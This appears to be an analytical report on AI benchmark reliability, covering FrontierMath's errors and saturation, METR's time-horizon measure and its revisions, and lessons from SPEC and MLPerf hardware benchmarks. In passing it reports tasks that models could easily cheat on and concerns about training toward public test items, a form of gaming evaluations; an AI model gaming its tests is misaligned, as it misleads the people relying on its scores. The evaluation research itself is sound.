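FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take a specialist days. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In February 2026 *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which grades 158 benchmarks, gave FrontierMath 0.61 for resistance to saturation, compared with 0.09 for GSM8K. It also said FrontierMath had the headroom needed for future models. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the tier as saturated.

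The first and last scores in this series come from different versions of the test. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch replaced the set in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors and that the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. A model that solves 40 of the other 41 scores 97.6%.

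The errors explain little of the rise in scores. If a third of the old answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, and the 5% at launch would correspond to about 7.5% on a test without errors. When Epoch scored a selection of earlier models on the corrected version, scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. On the rebuilt ImageNet, scores fell, but the rankings again stayed broadly similar.

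OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 private, which makes it possible to check for leaks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. That is 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the others, so there was no sign that access had helped. Astra missed at most about one problem in each group, so access can't explain its high score either.

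FrontierMath had expert authors, a hidden portion and an owner willing to correct it in public, but Tier 4 still remained useful for only 14 months. The best explanation is that models became good at this kind of mathematics. Astra's score is sound, but the test can no longer show which of two stronger models is better.

### Benchmarks in practitioners' decisions

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy and colleagues interviewed people who work with AI about how they use benchmarks. They concluded that scores mark relative progress, especially in academic research, but that most benchmarks give little help in deciding whether to deploy a system. A score of 80 is better than a score of 70, but neither shows whether a system is good enough for a particular job unless the test was designed for that job.

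The interviews with users support Koyejo's distinction between a compass and a certificate. They date from 2024 and can't show how many buyers rely on benchmarks anyway. Hardy and colleagues want experts in each field to help design the tests, and they expect that human evaluation would still be needed even with an ideal benchmark.

### Checklists and definitions

The most direct remedy is to build better benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices, from a benchmark's design to its retirement, and grades 24 benchmarks against them. Eriksson and colleagues report that only four of the 24 came with scripts to reproduce the results, and no more than ten ran the evaluation several times or reported statistical significance. Following these practices would mainly improve reliability, and would also let outsiders check rankings.

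Reuel and colleagues keep an online register of their assessments, and Bean and colleagues have added a checklist. Neither group has shown that benchmarks built from a checklist last longer or better predict performance on real work. The closest evidence comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who found that expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and that benchmarks with known defects were more saturated than those without. But the defective benchmarks were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9, so age may explain the second difference.

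No checklist of procedures helps if nobody has decided what the test is about. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, set out four levels, here with stereotyping as an example:

1. The background concept is everything that people mean by the word, including their disagreements.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "assigning a trait to a person because of the person's group".
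3. The instrument is whatever applies the definition, such as a set of prompts and a guide for labelling the answers.
4. The measurements are the labels on the individual answers.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. The example is realistic, since Eriksson and colleagues describe a review that found "stereotype" undefined in four fairness benchmarks. Without a definition, critics can't tell whether they object to the idea or to the prompts. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024) ask for equally explicit definitions of the setting in which people use a system and of the scoring rule.

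This remedy addresses problems with the construct, which better statistics can't repair. It is harder to judge how widely it has been adopted. Most of the papers in Bean and colleagues' sample gave a definition, but for 47.8% of those the concept was contested or had no clear definition. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, including Wallach, still describe the definition as a missing step in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026). They attribute this to the effort required and have built AI tools to help.

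### Hidden and renewed questions

Hiding questions protects a test from leaks, and FrontierMath shows that keeping part of a test hidden can also reveal whether access to the rest has helped anyone. Only four of Akhtar and colleagues' 60 benchmarks are private, which suggests that few organisers hide their questions. Hiding them does not prevent saturation caused by real progress.

Renewing the questions deals with both problems if the new ones are really new. Even Arena, which collects questions from the public every day, gets repeats. On average, about 20% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received from it duplicated or closely resembled others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a company that sees many of one month's questions has already seen some of the next month's.

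The most common form of renewal is to abandon the old test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Indian models get their best results on those tests, so readers can't place the two groups on one scale. Dropping old tests keeps rankings informative among the top models, but it prevents readers from tracking absolute performance over time.

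Epoch avoided such a break by scoring earlier models on the new FrontierMath. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, instead kept its weights unchanged when a review in August 2026 found that four of its seven parts were saturated. Its maintainer, who had defined saturation in advance, published the finding but judged that changing the weights after seeing the results would spoil the comparison.

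### Standing institutions

Benchmarks need years of upkeep, but researchers earn more credit for creating a new one than for repairing an old one. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want lasting evaluation institutions and shared norms, drawing on the safety testing of cars, aircraft and medicines. Eriksson and colleagues make a similar comparison and see no reason why AI could not have safety assurances like those of other regulated products. But they doubt that benchmarks alone can provide most of that assurance, and they ask for a standard way of judging which benchmarks to trust.

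Some of the proposed remedies are already in use. CAISI fixed its list of tests for DeepSeek before it saw the results, Epoch corrected FrontierMath's faulty problems, and Arena has logged changes to its scoring method since July 2025. Epoch's corrections are the clearest evidence that a remedy has had an effect, since without them FrontierMath would still mark correct answers wrong. Independence from AI companies is less common. OpenAI supports FrontierMath, and Arena gives companies conversations from its private trials to help them improve their models.

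### Neglect or a limit

Most of the faults these reviews count come from neglect, because some testers already avoid them. About 71 of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistics, and nothing about language models prevented the others from doing so. Unpublished scripts, wrong answer keys and hidden scores are avoidable too.

The reviews also can't rule out a limit. To do that, reviewers would have to check whether scores on a group of well-made benchmarks kept their meaning. Bean and colleagues found a weakness in nearly every paper they reviewed, so hardly any such benchmarks exist. The corrected FrontierMath comes closest, but it is only one benchmark.

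Testers can measure a disputed concept if they state which definition they are using. Careful work won't make everyone agree on what "harmless" means, but a tester can measure harmlessness under one definition, and someone who prefers another can measure that. The scores for each definition then stay stable, even while people argue about which one the law or a buyer should use.

Saturation limits any fixed test, because the test can't measure ability beyond what its hardest questions require. Testers can get past this limit by writing harder questions and giving the same models both tests for a period. This works only while somebody can write the harder questions and mark the answers. Eriksson and colleagues report an argument that what a benchmark can test is limited by its authors' knowledge. But a tester doesn't need to know an answer in advance if a computer can check it, as it can check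 a formal proof or the factors of a large number. A legal brief can't be checked this way, and its graders may one day know less law than the model that wrote it.

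## A case study: METR's time horizon, 2025 to 2026

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has spent nearly two years trying to maintain a single scale of AI ability as models outgrew the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that the best models of early 2025 beat experts on most exam-style problems but could not carry out substantial projects on their own, so rising exam scores showed little about their effect on real work. METR therefore decided to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete.

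### How METR fits a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. The model's own working time doesn't count, and it is usually several times shorter than the person's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

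1. METR collects self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark as passed or failed.
2. Contractors with about five years' experience do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
3. The model attempts each task several times.
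4. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT curve again, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty. METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. From 2019 to early 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

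### Why human time looked like a stable unit

METR measures time horizons in hours, a unit that does not change when a company releases a new model. It fits each model's curve separately, so adding or withdrawing one model does not affect the other models' horizons. The measure therefore needs no reference population of models, which considerably weakens the population objection. Testers can also try to extend the measure by looking for longer tasks.

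The unit also has some empirical support. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from models' results and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. The match between models and pupils on school exam questions was much weaker.

The unit still depends on which people are timed, though. METR likens its contractors to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Someone familiar with the code would finish sooner, so using such people as the standard would shorten every model's horizon. But testers can keep finding similar people to compare against for years, which they can't do with models.

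### The revision of January 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. These are the horizons, in minutes, of seven of the models it measured on both suites.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
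| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between their horizons differ. Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times that of the later GPT-4 on the old suite and 89 times on the new one. Most of the new figures lie within the old margins of error, so part of the change is noise. The two suites also share most of their tasks, so the agreement on order is less impressive than it would be with wholly new tasks.

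The estimated rate of progress also changed. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or from about 4.6 times growth a year to 6.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The complaint about arbitrary selection in the argument over general ability therefore holds even within one fairly narrow field.

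METR made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed different supporting software, and some had never been near the frontier, so METR had little reason to re-test them. To extend the trend back to 2019, it combined old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. The chart mixes the two partly because of model turnover, but also because METR chose not to re-test several models.

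### Twelve hours, or seven, or sixty-six

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had penalized steep curves and so made every curve slightly too flat. METR reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours, so the original was at most about 15 hours.

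The margin of error was much larger than the correction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that estimate literally.

The confidence interval is wide because the fitted success curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's fit put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, at roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. Together with the 12-hour 50% horizon, this implies a success rate of 60% on 6-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. To tell a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one, METR has to detect a difference of about 10 points in success rate. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and repeated attempts at the same task mostly end the same way, so the standard error of a success rate near 50% on those tasks is about 9 points.

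Since the data hardly fix the crossing point, modest decisions about the analysis move it a long way. METR tried several:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Rough correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

In the second row, the model gets credit for better results than it achieved, yet its horizon gets shorter. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten all of it, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures steepens the curve and shortens the horizon. METR (2026) describes a similar fault with very hard tasks, where doing better can lower a model's 80% horizon.

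The third row is the closest this history comes to evidence of optimization pressure. About 15% of the tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on some of these, a group of machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. It solved one of them every time, while its predecessor never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 really is good at this kind of problem and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That seems reasonable, though the checks would not detect training on similar problems.

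Errors in the human times affect the longest tasks most. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The tasks with the longest listed times are also the most likely to have been overestimated, because an overestimate can itself place a task among the longest. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

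### The suite runs out

Each of these problems would shrink if METR had more long tasks with properly measured human completion times, but such tasks are slow and expensive to make. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa wrote in reply to abstractapplic that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, and had already spent more than $150,000. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

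In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and suspected that colleagues might be unable to build comparable tasks hard enough to measure them. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours. The chart had lasted 14 months before that warning, as long as FrontierMath's hardest tier, even though METR had doubled the number of long tasks partway through.

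None of the five objections quite describes this failure. METR's unit remained usable, and nobody has shown that the tasks leaked. The problem is that long tasks are slow to add. To estimate reliably how long a week-long task takes, several people must each spend a week on it, and by then a better model may be out. A better-funded METR could have extended the suite further, so the episode shows that raising the ceiling is expensive, but not that it is impossible.

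METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new results on work relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

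These tasks are harder to use for measurement because, like legal briefs, they need an expert to grade them, and an expert's time is expensive. Relying on experts also makes judgment harder to train, since developers get the fastest gains where a machine can grade millions of attempts. A chart built only from tasks a machine can check would therefore overstate progress on the rest of the work.

METR already had little evidence to work with before the update. In September it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. This conclusion rested mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, which made both models (METR, 2026). That was enough for METR to say which model was ahead, but it gave no figure in hours.

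### What other analysts found in the data

METR publishes its results, so others have been able to check them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they fitted a flexible curve shared by all the models instead of a straight line, and let each task be harder or easier than its length suggests.

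The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For a model, a typical 30-minute task is only slightly harder than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This version predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures tried, with most of the gain coming from GPT-4-era models. The flat stretch may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon fell so far in the January revision, because where difficulty barely changes with length, a small change in success rate shifts the horizon a long way.

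This supports part of the objection that models are unlike human test-takers, since minutes of human work are an uneven measure of task difficulty for models. But in the same analysis, Nguyen and Fithian also ignored human time and plotted the models' abilities on the Rasch scale. Once rescaled to fit, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart seems to track a consistent quantity, though its values in that range are not really minutes.

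Critics have also doubted the trend itself. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential follows almost automatically from the shape of the curve, METR's habit of adding only models likely to set a record, and developers' efforts to improve on the same kinds of task. The first explanation looks wrong because the fitting never uses release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. The formula would have allowed the horizons to level off. The last explanation is harder to dismiss. If developers concentrate on software because they can train on it easily, the chart records progress in the area where they put in the most effort.

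*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the contractors were systematically faster or slower than a typical professional. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

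The difference arises because a constant error changes the horizons but not the ratio between them. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, a 12-hour horizon should be 5.2 hours and a 6-hour horizon 2.6, but the first is still double the second. An error that grows with task length would change the ratio. ErnestScribbler suspects such an error, since METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked for the data to check. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* similarly argues that 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty, but that forecasts based on the trend move by no more than about a year.

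These checks all reuse METR's tasks. The January revision changed some of the tasks, and the doubling time fell by a fifth. So the growth rate is robust to timing errors but more sensitive to the choice of tasks.

### Outside software

Software suits this method unusually well because a computer can mark the answers and a contractor can start on a task without knowing the client. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. METR doubted that the measure made sense at all for questions about videos, because longer videos were not reliably harder. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which the time humans needed also predicted models' success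 poorly.

A single horizon therefore can't describe a model's general ability, as we would expect from the objection from unbounded tasks. A separate horizon for each field could still work where longer tasks are harder for models, and testers can check whether they are before drawing a chart. Where they aren't, testers need a different unit. We can't tell from the METR record whether such a unit exists, and a success in software would be weak evidence that it does.

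## Historical comparison: computer speed benchmarks from Whetstone to MLPerf

Engineers who test computer speed can measure any program in seconds, and for about fifty years they have tested products whose makers try hard to beat the tests. Their history is therefore a good check on the claim that optimization makes measurement inherently unstable.

### Artificial programs

Early computer speed benchmarks were often short artificial programs. Harold Curnow and Brian Wichmann published one of the best known, Whetstone, in 1976. They used counts of how often scientific programs performed each basic operation to give Whetstone a similar mix. In 1984 Reinhold Weicker built Dhrystone the same way for programs that mostly handle text and whole numbers.

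These programs copied the mix of operations in real work but computed nothing that anyone wanted, so better compilers could distort their results. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a good one leaves out work that doesn't affect the output. In an extreme example from the benchmark guidance of SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a test runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. One compiler may skip the loop and appear a billion times faster than another.

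Dhrystone contained some work that compilers could remove, so Weicker published a second version in 1988 to prevent this. Dhrystone also copied strings of a fixed length, which compilers began to move in a few large pieces. In real programs, a string's length is often unknown beforehand, and the program has to search for its end.

Whetstone repeatedly calculated √(exp(ln(x)/t)), which equals exp(ln(x)/2t), so a compiler could skip the square root. John Hennessy and David Patterson wrote in a textbook that it would be surprising if anything except Whetstone ever used this shortcut, yet several compilers included it. The machines still gave correct answers and the timing was accurate, but the score no longer showed how fast they would do ordinary work.

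### One number from many programs

Computer makers founded SPEC in 1988 to agree on better tests. SPEC distributes its test programs as source code, so testers can compile them for many kinds of machine, and it checks that each machine produces the right output. A machine's score on a program is a reference machine's time divided by its own. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine takes 37,556 seconds and the tested machine about 2,956, for a score of 12.7.

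Combining the scores is harder than it looks. For example, machine A might take 10 seconds on one program and 100 on another, while machine B takes 20 and 50.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Average speed ratio, A as reference | Average speed ratio, B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 1 | (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 |
| Machine B | 20 seconds | 50 seconds | (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25 | 1 |

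Suppose computer A runs one program twice as fast as computer B, and B runs another twice as fast as A. If we average each computer's speeds relative to a reference computer, B comes out 25% faster when A is the reference, and A comes out 25% faster when B is the reference. An AI leaderboard that divides each score by a baseline model's score and averages the results has the same problem, so its rankings can depend on the choice of baseline.

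Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued in 1986 for the geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes the root. Here it is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, so the machines are equal whichever is the reference. The reference machine always cancels out. If it takes R₁ and R₂ seconds on the two programs, then

A's score / B's score = √(R₁R₂ / A₁A₂) / √(R₁R₂ / B₁B₂) = √(B₁B₂ / A₁A₂)

where A₁ is A's time on program 1, and so on. A question's difficulty cancels out in the Rasch model in a similar way. SPEC uses the geometric mean for its overall scores.

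But a consistent average can still fail to show which machine is faster for a particular user. B finishes the two programs in 70 seconds and A in 110, so B is faster for someone who runs each program once. If the first program runs five times for each run of the second, both machines take 150 seconds, and if it runs more often than that, A is faster. James E. Smith objected to the geometric mean in 1988 because it doesn't track total running time.

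There is therefore no correct mix of programs for measuring "computer speed", just as nobody has found the correct weights for general ability. But unlike with general ability, a buyer who knows their own mix of programs can add up the seconds each computer takes to run it.

### matrix300

SPEC's first suite, from 1989, had ten programs. One, matrix300, multiplied large tables of numbers, and SPEC included it to test a computer's memory. Compiler writers then found they could rearrange the multiplication into blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fast cache, after which the program hardly used main memory.

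*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, compares benchmark results from a standard and an enhanced compiler. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than 9 times faster but had essentially no effect on eight of the ten programs. With it, the machine ran matrix300 729.8 times as fast as the reference machine, a VAX-11/780, but ran the other programs only about 30 to 140 times as fast. A ninefold gain on one of ten programs multiplies their geometric mean by 9^(1/10), an increase of about 25%, even if the other nine don't improve.

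Working in blocks also speeds up other programs that multiply large tables, so using it on matrix300 wasn't cheating. But it removed the feature the test was supposed to measure, so the test lost construct stability. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite.

### An optimization for one program

SPEC objects to compiler improvements that help its tests and little else. In early 2024 it added a note to results that used certain versions of Intel's compiler, including a result for an HPE server (SPEC, 2023). According to the note, the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts documents between formats. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results carry the note.

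SPEC's published results show roughly how much the optimization raised scores. The next table compares two xFusion servers, one with two Intel Xeon Gold 6418H chips (SPEC, 2023) and one with four of the same chips (SPEC, 2024). The scores measure work done per unit of time, so four chips should score about twice as high as two.

| Program | Two chips, software of December 2022 | Twice that score | Four chips, software of December 2023 |
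|---|---|---|---|
| gcc | 403 | 806 | 806 |
| mcf | 751 | 1,502 | 1,500 |
| omnetpp | 347 | 694 | 690 |
| x264 | 847 | 1,694 | 1,670 |
| xalancbmk | 912 | 1,824 | 1,220 |
| Overall (all ten programs) | 461 | 922 | 890 |

Xalancbmk scored about 1.5 times as high per chip with the older software, probably because of the optimization, while the other programs in the table hardly differed. A Lenovo server with the same two chips and software from the same month scored 835 on xalancbmk, and its result from SPEC (2023) carries the note.

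The overall score per chip was about 4% higher with the older software, as expected from a 1.5-fold gain on one program in ten. Tom's Hardware cites Phoronix's estimate of a 9% gain on SPEC's integer programs, so the gain may have been larger on other versions of the test. A gain of either size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched machines but would not make a slow machine look fast.

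Other published results also helped expose the problem. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared one of the marked results with a newer, faster Intel chip tested on a later compiler. The newer chip scored higher on nine of the ten programs but lower on xalancbmk. But ServeTheHome points out that Intel had already removed the optimization by the time the note appeared. The affected compiler versions began with 2022.0, so buyers had probably relied on some of these scores for a year or more.

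General improvement can be hard to distinguish from tuning to the test. A reader of ServeTheHome's article suggested that other document converters might contain code like xalancbmk's, in which case the optimization could have helped real users. SPEC's rules for its 2026 suite address much of this question with an experiment. A tester runs an independently written real-world program 10 times with the optimization and 10 times without it, then compares the medians. If the program runs more than 1.75% faster with the optimization, SPEC accepts this as evidence that the optimization is general.

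SPEC's rules ban "benchmark specials", which include optimizations that recognize a SPEC program's name or depend on information that could only have come from a SPEC test. The committee decides unclear cases and can demand the source code.

SPEC's rules also require testers to describe every condition that affects performance, use parts that ordinary customers can obtain, and run each program at least twice. Testers must report a "base" score, which uses one set of compiler settings for all the programs in a suite. They may add a "peak" score, with settings chosen separately for each program. However, SPEC has no independent auditor and relies on testers to be honest. Members review results before SPEC posts them on its site, but testers may publish elsewhere without review.

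### Replacing the suite

SPEC replaces the whole suite every few years, and the 2026 version is the sixth replacement since 1989. SPEC released it on 5 May with 52 tests built from 38 applications, which the committee selected from more than 70 candidates (SPEC, 2026). The committee's members include the competitors AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia.

In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, committee chair Silber-Chaussumier gives another reason for the change besides optimization. The old programs no longer represented current work, because since 2017 processors had gained cores, memory designs had changed and open-source software had spread. The chair calls the process "always a catch-up game", since nobody can write benchmarks ahead of the hardware. According to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*, the new suite drops the rendering program Blender and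 the x264 video encoder, and adds the SQLite database and a Python interpreter.

For the first three months after the announcement, SPEC accepted results from either the old suite or the new one. For the next three, anyone who submitted a result from the old suite also had to submit one from the new suite. After six months, SPEC was to stop accepting results from the old suite. Some machines therefore have scores on both suites.

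SPEC still has no formula for converting old scores to new ones. In its own trials on real systems, machines with higher 2017 scores often had higher 2026 scores, but the correlation was far from perfect. ServeTheHome found that the new suite did not significantly change the relative positions of the several desktop chips it tested. Rankings on speed benchmarks are therefore fairly stable when the programs change, but score levels are not stable from one suite to the next, even though engineers measure everything in seconds.

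### MLPerf

MLPerf applies the same approach to machines that train and run AI models. Its first results came out in 2018, and the industry consortium MLCommons now runs it. The benchmark tests how fast a machine can train a given model or produce answers with it, not how capable the model is.

A machine can go faster by doing the work badly, so MLPerf sets a quality target before measuring speed. For years, one of its training tests measured how long a machine took to train an image classifier to 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Its tests of trained models require a minimum accuracy, often 99% of the reference model's.

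Suppose the reference model scores 76% and a chip processes 1,000 pictures a second at that accuracy. By rounding its numbers, the chip reaches 2,000 a second with 75.5% accuracy, and by rounding more coarsely, 4,000 a second with 70%. The benchmark requires 99% of the reference model's accuracy, or 75.24%, so the chip's score is 2,000.

The accuracy figure only has to show that the machine is running the model properly, so objections to ImageNet as a measure of vision don't affect the speed score.

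MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, every company runs an equivalent version of the same model, so differences in results come from the hardware and the software that runs the model. In the open division, companies may change the model, which leaves room for new ideas but makes results hard to compare. Companies submit their code with their results, and competitors inspect it before publication. MLCommons also supplies a test for stored answers, which sends a machine the same query repeatedly. A large gain in speed suggests the machine is reusing an answer instead of recomputing it.

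insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) calls the suite open-source, peer-reviewed and reproducible. There is some support for the last claim. In the April 2026 round, nine of AMD's partners submitted results for AMD chips, and NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that theirs came within 4% of AMD's own. Companies can try many configurations privately before they submit, as they could on Chatbot Arena, but luck adds much less to a score when repeated measurements agree this closely.

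MLCommons changes its tests much more often than SPEC does. In 2025 it replaced GPT-3 in its training tests with a version of Llama 3.1, a newer language model. In April 2026, version 6.0 of its tests for running models added text-to-video generation and a new object-detection test. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* lists an Nvidia engineer among the leaders of the text-to-video test and credits engineers from Dell and AMD with the object-detection test.

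Software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* states that software changes alone raised one system's output by up to 2.7 times between the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds. Because the model and the quality requirement stayed fixed, "2.7 times" has a clear meaning, which it would not have in a comparison of two models' exam scores. But the figure describes that system on that test, and a customer with a different model might gain less.

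MLPerf's weak point is that companies choose which tests to enter. taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that only Nvidia entered every model test in version 6.0, that AMD had no result for the DeepSeek-R1 model, and that Google did not submit its current chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and scenarios, so their results were only partly comparable. Even if each result is accurate, a buyer may be unable to rank the three companies.

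### What AI testers can take from this

The time a machine takes to run a program is clearly a physical quantity. An overall SPEC score is a convention built on measurements of that time, because a committee chose the programs and weighted them equally. SPEC does not claim that its scores can replace a test of the buyer's own application. Its benchmarking is better described as a well-run convention than as a science of computer speed, but it has been useful to buyers for nearly four decades.

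AI testers can adopt the same kind of convention, but most of them have no underlying measurement in a unit like seconds. People who disagree about how to weight SPEC's programs can go back to the running times, whereas people who disagree about how to weight mathematics and law have only percentages of correct answers, which depend on how hard the questions were. MLPerf's design suggests a partial solution, in which a tester fixes a task and a pass mark, then records how much money or time each AI system needs to reach it. The result is in a real unit, although it covers only that task.

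The history also weakens the optimization objection. Compiler writers exploited shortcuts in Whetstone, Dhrystone, matrix300 and xalancbmk, so Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco are right to expect individual tests to lose validity over time. But testers detected the shortcuts, and SPEC dropped matrix300 and marked the results that relied on the xalancbmk optimization. Testers can still usually tell which of two machines is faster.

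A critic can fairly reply that compilers are much easier to inspect than AI training. A SPEC member can buy the same server, compile the program with and without the optimization, and time both versions. Nobody outside an AI company can remove the part of a model's training that resembled the test, and even the company would have to train the model again, which is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a leading one. The nearest substitute, giving every model the same extra training, also requires access to the models.

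AI testers could adopt several of SPEC's practices without such access. They could require both a base score, with the same prompts and software around every model, and a peak score, with the developer's own. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 are in effect such a pair. Testers could also run an old test and its replacement side by side for a fixed period before retiring the old one.

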